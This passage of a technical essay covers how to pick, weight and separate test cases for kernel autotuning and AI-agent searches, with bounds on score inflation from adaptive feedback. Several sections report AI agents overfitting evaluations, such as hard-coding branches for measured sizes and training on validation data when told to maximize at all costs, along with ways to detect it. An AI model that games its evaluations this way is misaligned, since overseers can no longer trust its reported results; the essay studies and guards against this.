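| Uniform | Large sizes | Small sizes, exact multiples |
| Log-uniform | All orders of magnitude | Exact multiples, narrow regimes |
| Space-filling | Every dimension evenly | Most combinations, narrow regimes |
| Stratified by regime | Every known regime | Regimes nobody has identified |
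| Production traces | What users run, and how often | Rare and future uses |
| Cluster representatives | The main kinds of behavior in a large collection | Inputs unlike any in the collection |

Another option is to ask a language model for sizes. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a training set for which a model proposed realistic dimensions for every problem, because differences in speed are hard to see on trivial shapes. A kernel that adds 128 numbers, for instance, spends most of its time starting up. Asking a model is an easy way to avoid toy sizes, but it may not propose any that divide unevenly, and its proposals may not match what users run.

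Each strategy misses different cases, so a mixture is safer than any single one. For a general library, a reasonable set combines sizes drawn log-uniformly, the sizes that users run most, and a size on each side of every known boundary.

The number of cases grows quickly when several things vary. Eight row counts, three data types, two data distributions and two GPUs make 96 combinations. Testing every pair of values at least once takes only 24 cases, one for each combination of row count and data type, with the distribution and GPU varied across them. The smaller set can miss a slowdown that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a small matrix of 32-bit numbers on the older GPU.

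### Reducing 1,397 videos to eight

When inputs are too complex to describe by size, measurements can show which of them behave alike. Lesoil and colleagues encoded 1,397 videos with x264, using 201 settings for each, and compared how the settings ranked by bitrate, the amount of data per second of video. They then put videos with similar rankings into the same cluster. This produced four groups:

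| Group | Videos | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 470 | Sports and news |
| Large | 219 | High-resolution video |
| Still | 292 | Lectures with a fixed background |
| Standard | 416 | Mixed |

An x264 option called mbtree tends to raise the bitrate of videos in the action group and lower it in the other three. A tuner that tested only sports videos would switch it off, and the lectures would then take up more space than necessary. Lesoil and colleagues built a benchmark of eight videos, two from each group, choosing ones that take little computation to encode.

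Reusing settings across videos provides evidence that the groups work. For bitrate, a setting chosen for one video lost 34% on average when reused on a random other video, compared with 13% between videos in the large group. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because another passage of the study gives an average loss for bitrate of about 9%. The results are clearer for two other programs. Within groups, the average loss fell from 49% to between 1% and 12% for poppler, the PDF library, and from 44% to between 7% and 14% for Node.js, which runs JavaScript.

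These figures are for a setting taken from one input and used on another in the same group. They make it likely that a setting tuned on all eight videos together would do well on the other 1,389, but they don't measure that directly.

Clustering also takes a lot of computation up front. Finding the eight videos took 280,797 encodings, so the method is worthwhile only if people reuse the result many times. New videos need less computation, because properties such as resolution and the amount of movement indicate their group without any encoding. Grouping barely helps for programs that are not sensitive to their inputs. ImageMagick, an image editor, lost only 6% in execution time when settings chosen for one image were used on another random image, and 1% to 6% when both images were in the same group.

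The groups apply to only one program and one measure of performance. Eight videos that represent x264's bitrate may be a poor choice for tuning its speed, and there is no reason to expect them to suit another encoder.

### Shapes and weights from production

A company that already runs the code can record the cases it encounters instead of guessing them. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* introduces Atrex-Bench, a benchmark based on traces of Alibaba's clusters, which have more than 10,000 accelerators. The researchers collected 1,303 profiles of about 20 deployed models and grouped the kernels into 30 operators, such as attention and normalization.

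Raw traces contain many near-duplicate shapes because almost every prompt has a different length. The researchers kept the exact dimensions set by each model's architecture but grouped token counts into ranges, from one token at a time to very long prompts. This left 440 shapes. The method is a form of stratified sampling, with the strata taken from real use.

An operator's number of shapes is a poor guide to its importance. Normalization has 56 of the 440 shapes (13%) because it occurs in many sizes, but it accounts for only 2.5% of the weight. The main attention operator has 25 shapes (6%) and accounts for 36.1% of the weight. An average over shapes would therefore count normalization more than twice as much as attention. Five operators account for about 64% of the weight.

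The weight of an operator is proportional to

Σ (application's share of accelerator hours) × (operator's share of that application's GPU time).

Suppose one application uses 75% of the hours and spends 40% of its GPU time on an operator, while another uses 25% and spends 20% on it. The operator's weight is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.35, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

Atrex-Bench calculates an operator's share of GPU time separately for reading the prompt and generating the answer, and averages the two if the operator runs in both phases. This keeps both phases visible but distorts each operator's share of the total. An operator that runs only in the prompt phase and takes 20% of it is counted at 20%, even if that phase makes up just a tenth of the application's GPU time. Shares of total GPU time are the better choice if the only goal is a lower bill.

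The weights changed the comparison between models. Each kernel's score is the shortest time possible on the hardware divided by the time the kernel takes. For the median operator, GPT-5.5 scored 0.129 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.104. In the weighted average, the gap grew to 0.107 against 0.059 because Opus did poorly on compute-bound operators, which include the ones with the largest weights. Part of the change may come from using an average instead of a median.

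The benchmark uses an arithmetic average because a geometric mean would be zero if a model failed on a single operator, whatever it achieved on the other 29. That is sensible for comparing models. But an operator's result is the median over the shapes on which its kernel is correct, so if the score were the objective of a search, the search could make the kernel slower on almost half of those shapes without lowering the score. An agent that optimizes against production shapes needs a score that counts each one.

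Traces also become outdated, because a new model can introduce shapes that no earlier trace contains. The weights therefore need to be recalculated as the workload changes, which the researchers plan to do.

### An experiment with narrower training data

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of cases affects a scheduling policy. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, to find a cheaper way of renting cloud computers. *Spot instances* are rented computers that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones, but the provider can take them back at any moment, and each restart takes time. The policy decides when to use a spot instance, when to pay full price and when to wait, and it must finish the job by its deadline.

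The best policy saved 7% more on average than the best published one. It tracks how stable the supply of spot instances has been and waits if they seem likely to disappear quickly. The best threshold for what counts as stable depends on the availability records used in the search. If those records cover only long, steady periods, policies that wait will not score better than those that don't.

Cheng and colleagues report that limiting the search to a single availability pattern led to worse results on workloads outside the evaluation set, and they recommend broad test sets that include unusual cases. Their published experiment supports this only weakly. They compare policies evolved on 3% of the training data with policies evolved on all of it, and show the results as graphs without stating the size of the loss. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an extended version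 of the paper, describes the curves as similar in shape, with the evolved policy and its two competitors in the same order in both conditions. A small sample can also contain several availability patterns, so using less data is not quite the same as using one pattern.

The recommendation is sound, but the bin-packing rules that failed on other item sizes are better evidence for it.

For their main search, Cheng and colleagues sampled 30% of the traces from each combination of conditions, such as region, restart delay and processor type. This guarantees that every listed condition appears in the sample, whereas a random 30% of the whole collection could miss some.

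### How the summary score steers the search

A search uses a single number to decide whether a candidate replaces the incumbent, and the way that number combines the cases can reverse the decision. Suppose a candidate kernel has speedups over the incumbent of 3.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6 on four cases. The arithmetic mean is 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.16, and the minimum is 0.6. If the first three cases originally took one second each and the last took ten, the total time rises from 13 seconds to 19, an overall speedup of 0.68.

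A second kernel is 1.1 times as fast as the original on every case. The four scores disagree about which one to keep:

| Score | First kernel | Second kernel | Search keeps | Suitable aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of speedups | 1.40 | 1.10 | First | None of those below |
| Geometric mean of speedups | 1.16 | 1.10 | First | A library whose users' mix of cases is unknown |
| Minimum speedup | 0.60 | 1.10 | Second | No case may become slower |
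| Speedup of total time | 0.68 | 1.10 | Second | Lower cost for a known workload |

The arithmetic mean steers a search toward cases that are already fast. Raising a speedup from 3 to 4 adds as much to the score as raising one from 0.6 to 1.6, but saves far less time if both cases started out equally long. If all four cases originally took one second each, the first kernel would still take exactly four seconds in total, despite its mean speedup of 1.4.

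Weights do not repair this. Weighting the first kernel's speedups by the original times gives an arithmetic mean of 0.85, still well above the true 0.68. The correct formula for the overall speedup is

1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ),

where sᵢ is the speedup on case i and wᵢ is that case's share of the original running time.

In a geometric mean, doubling the speed of one case offsets halving the speed of another. This is reasonable when nobody knows which case matters more, but it lets a search accept several slowdowns in exchange for one large speedup, as happened with the magnetism kernel.

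The tile example shows the same conflict without any bad code. Running each of the five output sizes worked out earlier once takes 14 units of time with large tiles and 15.9 with small ones, so large tiles are better on total time. Small tiles are slightly better on the geometric mean of the slowdown over oracle, at 1.14 against 1.15, and clearly better on the worst slowdown, at 1.25 against 1.60. If the program runs the 1024×1024 case ten times as often as each of the others, small tiles are also better on total time, at 21.6 units against 23.

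If the original code is already near the hardware's limit on one case, the minimum speedup can hardly rise above 1, so a search that maximizes it gains nothing by improving the other cases. It works better to minimize total time and reject any candidate whose speedup falls below a floor of, say, 0.95 on any case. The floor also protects cases with a small weight, which the search would otherwise slow down for a tiny gain on a heavily weighted one. The search should also reject any candidate that gives a wrong answer on any case, whatever its weight.

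An AI agent's results can also depend on how much detail it sees behind the score. Cheng and colleagues tested this in the scheduling task. The agent's policies reduced costs by 7.7% when it saw only the overall figure, by 13.0% when it saw the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it saw a full breakdown for every trace. They attribute the smaller reduction with full detail to overfitting. But in their main comparison, repeated runs of this task had standard deviations of about 0.5% to 5% of the cost, so the difference between 13.0% and 10.2% could be chance.

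### The cost of more cases

Each added case makes every candidate take longer to test. The Helion search described earlier needed nearly ten minutes to try 1,520 settings on one shape. With ten shapes, it would take up to 98 minutes, or it could try only about 152 settings in the original time. *Hardware-Aware Features for CUTLASS Kernel Selection* reports an exhaustive test of 17 shapes, each in four memory layouts, that required 3.9 million measurements.

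Testing programs on a few cases first can save time. GEPA, one of the search systems that Cheng and colleagues compared, runs each new program on a small batch and moves on to the full set only if the program improves. The batch should include a case from each regime, or the filter will discard programs that help only in regimes missing from the batch.

Optimizing against more varied cases also lowers peak speed if the search is limited to producing one version. In the same CUTLASS measurements, a single fixed setting reached on average 71% of the best speed for each shape and layout, a slowdown of about 1.4×.

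Some kernels need few cases because their settings hardly affect performance. Sharma and colleagues found matrix-vector multiplication much less sensitive to its settings than matrix multiplication, and concentrated on tuning matrix multiplication. When a kernel needs more cases, a case is worth including if it would change which candidate wins. Two cases that always rank the candidates in the same order are redundant, so one can be dropped and its weight added to the other.

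## Running the search without overstating the score

Even when the test cases are well chosen, the winning candidate's score on them overstates how well it will do on new cases. The search keeps the candidate with the highest score, which reflects some luck on those particular cases as well as real speed, and the luck doesn't carry over. How much of the score is luck depends mainly on how many cases the search measured and whether it used earlier results to write later candidates.

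### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates that are all equally fast on average. On any one case, a candidate's speed typically differs from its average by 10%, because some shapes suit it better than others. Averaging over N cases shrinks this spread to 10%/√N, which is 5% for four cases. If the averages follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears about 16% faster than average. With 64 cases, the spread is 1.25% and the winner appears about 4% faster, but in both examples its expected advantage on new cases is 0%.

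Statisticians call this error *selection bias*. For other numbers of equally good candidates, the winner's apparent lead is:

| Candidates | 4 cases | 16 cases | 64 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 100 | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 12% | 6% |

Testing on four times as many cases halves the error, while trying a thousand times as many candidates raises it only from 16% to 24%. A short search on few cases can therefore give a more misleading score than a very long search on many cases.

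The log of such a search would look like steady progress. If 1,000 equally good candidates are tested in random order, six or seven on average will score higher than every earlier candidate.

Timing each candidate repeatedly averages out noise in the timings, but a candidate that happens to suit the four measured shapes will suit them every time. Reducing that part of the error requires measuring more shapes.

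Real candidates differ in quality, so testing on more cases also leads to a better choice. Suppose the true speeds of the 1,000 candidates have a standard deviation of 5%. With four cases, luck adds an equal spread to the measured speeds, so the winner appears 23% faster than average but is really about 11% faster. With 64 cases, the winner appears only 17% faster but is really about 16% faster.

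### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

These figures assume a bell curve and a known spread. A more general guarantee needs only scores between 0 and 1, such as speed as a fraction of the hardware's limit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, give the standard argument. For one candidate and N random cases, the chance that the measured average is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²N), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. For M candidates, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives

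ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) ).

With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 1.15 for four cases, which is too large to be informative because scores only range from 0 to 1. For 64 cases, ε is 0.29, so a kernel that measures 0.70 could have a true score as low as 0.41. Certifying every score to within 0.1 takes about 530 cases.

The bound is much looser than the 4% in the example because it also covers scores that jump between 0 and 1 from case to case. A tighter bound is possible when the scores vary less.

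The formula also assumes that the cases are drawn independently and at random from the population that matters, which is often not true in kernel searches. A hand-picked set with one size on each side of every known boundary may be an excellent test, but the formula doesn't apply to it. Drawing sizes at random within each regime restores the guarantee for each regime separately, where N is the number of cases in that regime.

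The other assumption is that the M candidates don't depend on the cases. This holds for an autotuner that samples 1,000 settings at random from a fixed list, but not for an agent that reads one round's results before writing the next candidate.

### Candidates built from earlier results

Blum and Hardt show how much difference this makes with an attack on a competition's leaderboard. The task is to guess thousands of hidden yes-or-no labels, and the leaderboard reports the accuracy of each submission. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small agreements.

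With 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, the best single submission would score about 52%, and the combined one about 57%. On any other labels, both would be right half the time. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 labels that counted toward the leaderboard and 8,000 that did not. The final submission appeared to do much better than chance on the first group but did no better than chance on the second.

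For k random submissions and n labels, the error of the best single submission grows as √(ln k / n), and the error of the combined submission grows as √(k/n). Increasing k from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first error by 1.4 and the second by 10.

### What one bit per round gives away

Alongside the experiment on Metal kernels, Gallego proves two bounds for such searches. The first limits how far a score can exceed its true value, based on the amount of feedback the agent receives. In a search with ten rounds and one yes-or-no answer per round, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers. The agent learns about the cases only through these answers, so once its random choices are fixed, one could list in advance every candidate it might write and apply the bound for fixed candidates to the whole list.

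For k bits of feedback and scores between 0 and 1, the measured score exceeds the true one by at most

r = √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − β. Ten bits have almost the same effect as 1,000 fixed candidates, so certifying a score to within 0.1 again takes about 530 cases.

With the three measured cases in Gallego's tasks, r would be 1.33 after ten rounds even if the agents received only one bit per round. They actually received three speeds per round, and counting each as a 64-bit number gives 1,920 bits and an r of 14.9. Certifying a score to within 0.1 would then take about 67,000 cases. The bit count treats every digit as information about the cases, although many digits only record timing noise. An r of 14.9 therefore means that the theory gives no guarantee for such a search, but it doesn't predict how large the error will be.

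The second bound shows that even one bit per round can inflate a score. Suppose the search measures 48 cases drawn at random from 12 equally common kinds, and a program can tell which kind it is running on. By chance, the sample contains more cases of some kinds than of others. The agent first submits a program that is faster than a reference version on kind 1 and slower by the same amount on kind 2. If this program beats the reference, the sample contains more cases of kind 1 than of kind 2. Five more rounds test the other five pairs of kinds in the same way.

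The agent then writes a program that is fast on the more common kind in each pair and slow on the other. Over the whole population, it is exactly as good as the reference version, but it scores higher on the sample. If a branch can raise or lower the score by σ and there are m kinds, the expected inflation is at least

(σ/8) × √(m/N).

With σ at half the full range, this guarantees 3 points of inflation on a scale of 0 to 100 for six bits of feedback. In Gallego's simulation, the inflation was about 14 points. Both bounds grow as √(k/N), so no one can tighten either by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. Gallego checked the proofs in Lean, taking two classical inequalities as given.

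The strategy works only because the program can recognize which kind of case it is running. If it had to treat every kind alike, the agent could not use what it learned about the sample. Kernels can usually recognize cases without extra work, because they have to read the matrix size or the modulus anyway. The agent can use this strategy without intending to cheat. Opus's branch for d = 2 in the sumcheck task has the same structure.

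The proof uses comparisons with a fixed reference version, whereas a keep-the-better loop compares each candidate with the best version so far. This difference rarely matters in practice, because an agent can compare any two candidates it has submitted if the harness reports their scores.

### Cases too numerous to list

A program with branches for particular cases benefits from them only if its author knows or guesses which cases will come up. Gallego compares varying a Kyber kernel's modulus with varying its problem size. Only a handful of moduli are in standard use, so a few branches cover nearly all of them. If the problem size is drawn from about 100,000 possible values, a branch for one size has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the next draw.

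If a program has L named branches and no case has a probability above μ, the expected inflation is at most

2σL × √(μ/N).

For 128 branches, 2,048 measured cases and 100,000 possible sizes, this comes to 0.018σ. If there are 128 equally common kinds of case that a program can identify, the agent is guaranteed to gain at least 0.031σ from the same number of measured cases, and it gained about 0.14σ in simulation.

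The limit holds only if the program's author chooses which cases to name without knowing which ones are tested. An agent that can see the measured sizes can name all of them, however many others exist, as GPT-5.5 did in its Fourier transform. A large range of possible sizes therefore protects a held-out test that the agent never sees, but not a test that uses the same three sizes throughout the search and lists them in every report.

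A program can also group cases instead of naming them, for example with a single branch that handles all sizes above 2,000. Gallego simulated this with 25,600 equally likely values. Naming single values produced 0.017 times the inflation that the theory allows, while sorting the values into ranges produced 0.79 times. A program can also suit the measured data without any branch, as the bucket-sum kernels did by relying on evenly spread points. Having many possible cases makes naming them ineffective, but it doesn't prevent the other two strategies.

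### Why reused tests often hold up

Gallego's bounds build on a theory that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues introduced in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). The theory covers analysts who choose each new question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The same group then described a *reusable holdout* in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Analysts can use the training data freely, but they can access the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits what they learn. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a version that gives only yes-or-no answers.

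Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies the idea to competitions. It compares each submission with the participant's best score so far. If the new score is better by a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded; otherwise it repeats the old one. Participants never see small differences, so they can't combine them as in the majority-vote attack. The error grows at most as (log k / n)^(1/3), much more slowly in k than the √(k/n) error of an ordinary leaderboard.

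When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. There was little overfitting to prevent. They suggest this is because people who use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are already following the Ladder's rule.

This fits with Gallego's lower bound. In that attack every answer carries new information, but in an ordinary search most candidates lose, and a long string of "no" answers reveals little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) count about 14 million possible patterns of improvements for a search that makes 50 attempts and stops at its seventh improvement, compared with more than 500 trillion sequences of 49 free yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 validation cases, their bound certifies the final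 score to within 4.7 percentage points. With 64 cases, the margin grows to 42 points, so the bound is of little use to someone who tunes a kernel on a few dozen shapes.

Bertran and colleagues also tested limited feedback by having Claude agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modeling. In one condition, the agents saw each model's numerical validation score, and in the other they learned only whether the model beat the best so far. Agents with yes-or-no feedback did as well or slightly better on held-out data for all eight tasks. Apparently, most useful changes were large enough for this feedback to detect.

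The same agents overfitted when the researchers let them read the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The agents had often trained their models on the validation examples.

To detect overfitting, the researchers gave a fresh agent the training data and a summary of the method, but no validation data. The summary was limited to 128 tokens, too short to include facts about individual validation examples. They flagged a checkpoint if the fresh agent fell more than 5% short of the original result. This caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

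The check would be less reliable for kernels. "Add a fast path for d = 2" fits easily into 128 tokens, and a fresh agent could use it to reproduce the whole speedup on the measured cases. A short description is evidence that a result didn't come from luck with a random sample, but if all the measured cases have the same value of d, it can't show that the speedup extends to other values.

### Over-tuning in solvers and learning algorithms

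Researchers who tune general-purpose solvers call this problem *over-tuning* and have studied it for years. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) collects examples, mostly from programs that search for a solution to a large logical formula. Running many settings on both the tuning cases and the test cases and comparing the two rankings can show whether over-tuning is likely. For the solver Clasp on one family of puzzles, the rank correlation was 0.99, so tuning on one set was almost as good as tuning on the other.

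For the solver Lingeling, the correlation among the tuned settings was only 0.15. The tuner made the solver faster on the cases it measured, but not on others. An earlier study had removed the hard cases from the tuning set and used them as the test set, a mismatch that a longer search could not have fixed.

A solver can even be over-tuned to particular random seeds. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned one randomized solver on a single problem and then ran it on that problem with 1,000 new seeds. The search that used one fixed seed got the best score on its own seed, but its settings did poorly on the new ones. Searches with 10 or 100 seeds improved more slowly, but their settings did better on the new seeds. Kernel developers can take the same precaution with random input data, since changing the seed is easy.

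A search also selects for bugs that improve the score. When the team tuned the solver Glucose for speed, they found settings that seemed to set a new record on industrial problems. But those settings triggered a bug that made the solver report some solvable problems as unsolvable, which saved it from solving them. When the team reconstructed the search, the first settings that triggered the bug appeared within 300 to 3,000 seconds. Their remedy is to check every answer independently during the search and give wrong answers the worst possible score.

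The best evidence on how often overtuning happens comes from machine learning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed tuning runs from seven studies, counting a run as overtuned if its final incumbent did worse on test data than an earlier incumbent. Among runs that had found a noticeable improvement, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% lost the whole improvement and ended up worse than the default or first setting. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs overtuned.

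In the study that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, the odds of overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500. Averaging each score over 25 splits of the data, instead of using one split, lowered the odds by 38%. Both changes make each score less noisy, as testing a kernel on more shapes would.

### Separate cases for search, selection and testing

The simplest protection is to report a score from cases that weren't used to choose the winner. Testing a single finished candidate on 64 new random cases shrinks the bound from 0.29 to 0.17, because M is now 1. More importantly, the score is no longer biased in the winner's favor, however long or adaptive the search was.

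A third set of cases is useful between the search and the test. Suppose the ten best of the 1,000 equal candidates are then timed on 64 new cases. The one that runs fastest on them will appear about 2% faster than it is. That error is far smaller than 16%, but picking the best of ten still inflates the score, so the final figure has to come from cases that neither step used.

Eggensperger and colleagues apply the same rule to repeated searches. If a team runs the tuner 12 times, it should use the tuning cases to choose among the 12 results and run only the chosen one on the test cases. Reporting the best of 12 test results would reintroduce selection bias.

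Google DeepMind used such a split when its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, optimized tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train the company's Gemini models. Engineers collected the input shapes that users of the kernel ran. AlphaEvolve optimized for half of them, and the engineers kept the other half to test whether the result worked more generally. The agent wrote a rule that picks a tile size for any shape and did not change the arithmetic, so it could not introduce wrong answers.

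According to Google DeepMind (2025), the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than an existing rule designed by experts, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind did not publish separate figures for the two halves, so the size of any loss on unseen shapes is unknown. Both halves came from the same users, so the test covered new shapes from a familiar workload. The shorter training time is more convincing because it shows that the rule helped in real use.

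An experiment with research agents suggests that scoring models consistently can matter more than keeping a separate dataset for choosing the final one. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) divided the labeled data of 30 Kaggle competitions into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final model. The agents never saw the labels in the last two parts, and a separate program calculated every score. Their average leaderboard position was 13.0 percentile points higher after 24 hours, and 18.4 higher after 72 hours, than that of agents that made their own splits and reported their own scores.

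Choosing the final model with the search data worked almost as well as choosing it with the unseen data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier agents got worse over time because of inconsistent scoring rather than because they memorized the validation data. Their agents could win with an easy random split, and a bug in one agent's scoring code produced a perfect score regardless of the data. Earlier agents also lost 9 to 13 points by submitting the wrong model, and part of that loss probably came from how they measured their models.

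Keeping separate sets leaves less data for the search, which is a problem when data is scarce. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which reserving data for the final choice made the results worse for this reason. This is less of a problem for kernels. Labeled examples are hard to get, but anyone can generate another matrix size, and the limit is the time it takes to measure it.

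The number of cases needed depends on how much they differ. Eggensperger and colleagues advise that 50 may be enough if the cases are similar, but that a varied set needs at least 300, and preferably more than 1,000. These are rules of thumb for solvers. The kernel searches described earlier used between one and a few dozen cases.

### Racing and re-measuring the incumbent

Measuring 1,000 candidates on 64 cases each takes 64,000 measurements, most of them on candidates that are clearly slow. *Racing* concentrates the measurements on candidates that could still win. A race might run all 1,000 candidates on four cases, the best 250 on another 12, and the best 60 on another 48. The 60 finalists have then run on 64 cases each, and the whole race takes 9,880 measurements.

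Tuners for solvers have long worked this way. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) describes FocusedILS, a method that runs each new setting once and adds runs only for promising ones. It can also stop a run that has already taken too long to be competitive. *ParamILS* (2014) explains that FocusedILS compares two settings on the same cases in the same order. The paper also proves that, with unlimited time, the method will find the best setting on its list.

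When time is limited, a tuner can eliminate the wrong candidates in an early round. Eggensperger and colleagues report that on one benchmark, tuning made Clasp slower even on the cases used for tuning. The tuner had replaced its incumbent after running only some of those cases, which did not represent the rest.

A search should also keep measuring its incumbent, the best setting found so far. The incumbent leads partly through luck, and if its score is 16% too high, it will usually beat a challenger that is actually 10% faster. FocusedILS counters this by adding runs for strong settings during the search. Repeating the same cases removes only timing noise, so the incumbent also needs to run on new cases, and the challenger has to run on those too.

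The two must also run under identical conditions. Eggensperger and colleagues gave two tuners different forms of the same file path, one longer than the other. This changed the solver's running time by up to 20%, because the length of the path affected how the solver's data lay in memory.

Running the challenger and the incumbent on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because anything that affects both equally cancels out. The search can then require a minimum lead. If the difference between the two programs has a standard deviation of 6% from case to case, the standard error of the average difference over 16 cases is 1.5%. A practical version of the Ladder requires a lead of one standard error, but an equally good challenger passes that test about one time in six. With 1,000 equally good challengers, the search would need a lead of about 3.9 standard errors, or 5.8%, to keep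 the chance of any false win below 5%.

Such a strict margin would reject many real improvements of 2% or 3%. With 64 cases, the margin falls to 2.9%. A reasonable compromise is to let candidates with small leads continue to the next stage of a race and require the full margin only before the final replacement.

Drawing new test cases in every round goes a step further, since a program gains nothing from code written for a size that won't be tested again. Gallego leaves this option to later work. The evidence from machine learning is mixed. Schneider and colleagues found that using a new random split of the data for each setting made overtuning slightly more likely overall. It clearly helped in searches that scored each setting on a single split and used one particular measure of accuracy, where a lucky split could no longer favor the same settings throughout.

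### How much feedback to give and when to stop

Giving an agent less feedback limits what it can exploit, but it can also make the search less effective. Bertran and colleagues' agents did no worse with one bit of feedback, whereas in the cloud-scheduling experiment described earlier, agents saved more when they saw their five worst cases than when they saw only a total. These results need not conflict, because a yes or no is enough to choose between two training methods, but fixing a slow kernel requires knowing which shape is slow.

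With separate search and selection sets, the agent can see full details for the search cases, including the time for each shape, while the selection cases stay hidden. If the search uses the selection cases to decide when to stop, the agent should get at most a yes or no from them. The harness has to enforce these limits. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation data out of the agents' workspace, so the limit did not depend on the agents following instructions.

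Stopping a search early gives only limited protection against overtuning. Schneider and colleagues found that longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, but in their model the effect peaked after about 380 of 500 trials. Ending the search when further gains looked smaller than the noise reduced the size of overtuning by about a quarter in runs where overtuning was already mild. Stopping early can also end a search before the best candidate appears. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' study, agents were still improving after 72 hours once their scores were consistent.

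It makes more sense to set the length of the search by its cost, before looking at any results, than to keep searching until the score looks impressive. A team that waits for an impressive score is likely to stop when luck has raised it.

The final test can also leak information into the search. If a kernel fails and the team goes back to improve it, the next version depends on the test result, even if the team learned only that the kernel failed. After ten such attempts, ten bits have leaked, and the test cases offer no more protection than the search cases would after ten rounds of yes-or-no feedback. The team can avoid this by drawing new test cases after each failure and adding the old ones to the search set.

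## One general version, several versions, or retuning

A search over well-chosen cases often finds no single version that is fastest on all of them. In the tile example, running all five output sizes once takes 14.0 units of time with large tiles and 15.9 with small ones. A program that contains both kernels and always picks the faster one takes 13.2. This is only 6% less than with large tiles alone, but it avoids the 60% loss that large tiles have at size 1024.

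A developer has four options:

| Option | Main cost | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| One compromise version | Lost speed on the cases it fits badly | The best settings are similar everywhere, or the workload is narrow |
| A few versions and a rule that picks one | Choosing and testing the versions, mistakes by the rule | Many shapes or GPUs that fall into a few regimes |
| A version for every case | A search for each case | A fixed list of heavily used shapes |
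| Retuning when the case changes | A delay at each new case | Each case runs many times before the next one |

### One version for many devices

Price and McIntosh-Smith tuned a Jacobi solver, a program that solves systems of equations by repeated approximation, to find one compromise version for ten devices. They tuned it separately on each device and ran the results on the other nine, where the kernels could lose much of their speed. They then had the tuner optimize for all ten devices at once. According to Hochgraf and Pai, the resulting kernel kept its speed across devices much better. Price and McIntosh-Smith's study did not address changes in the input, so it shows only that a compromise between devices is possible.

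Hochgraf and Pai found that CLBlast's default setting for matrix multiplication, tuned on one matrix shape, did badly on some others. They then tuned a single kernel for each GPU on all the shapes they had measured on that GPU, and it beat the default on four of five GPUs. The program still contained only one version of the kernel, and the gain came from tuning on more shapes.

A single kernel shared by all five GPUs was competitive with CLBlast's separately tuned kernels on every GPU except Intel's HD500. Many of the HD500's measurements had failed, so it supplied only 15% of the results in the score, compared with 22% for AMD's Vega. A compromise version favors the cases that count most in the score, even when they count more only because of how the data happened to be collected.

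Some AI-written kernels also carry over to other GPUs. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to speed up the KernelBench tasks on an A100. The median speedup was 1.42 on that GPU and between 1.18 and 1.34 on four others. At least half of the kernels were therefore worth using on each GPU, although versions tuned for that GPU might have been faster.

### A few versions chosen together

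The best set of versions need not include the best single version. Suppose kernel A has a slowdown over oracle of 1.2 on each of two shapes. Kernel B has slowdowns of 1.0 and 3.0, and kernel C has 3.0 and 1.0. A is the best choice for a program with one kernel, but B and C together are optimal on both shapes.

Hochgraf and Pai therefore score whole sets of kernels, a method they call portability tuning. For every combination of GPU and shape, they take the fastest kernel in the set and calculate its slowdown relative to the oracle. The set's score is the geometric mean of these slowdowns. They applied the method to their timings of up to 64 shapes on five GPUs.

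The measurements took from 17 hours on NVIDIA's Quadro to over a week on the two Intel GPUs. Once they exist, scoring a set requires only looking up the times, but there are far too many sets to check. Finding the best three of the Quadro's 1,343 settings for ten shapes would take over 24 billion lookups. Hochgraf and Pai tried three shortcuts:

- A general-purpose autotuner searches over sets of kernels in the same way that it would search over settings.
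- Clustering groups the cases on which the same settings are fast or slow, and then picks the best setting for each group.
- A decision tree divides the cases by their properties, with one branch for each version allowed, and picks the best setting for each branch.

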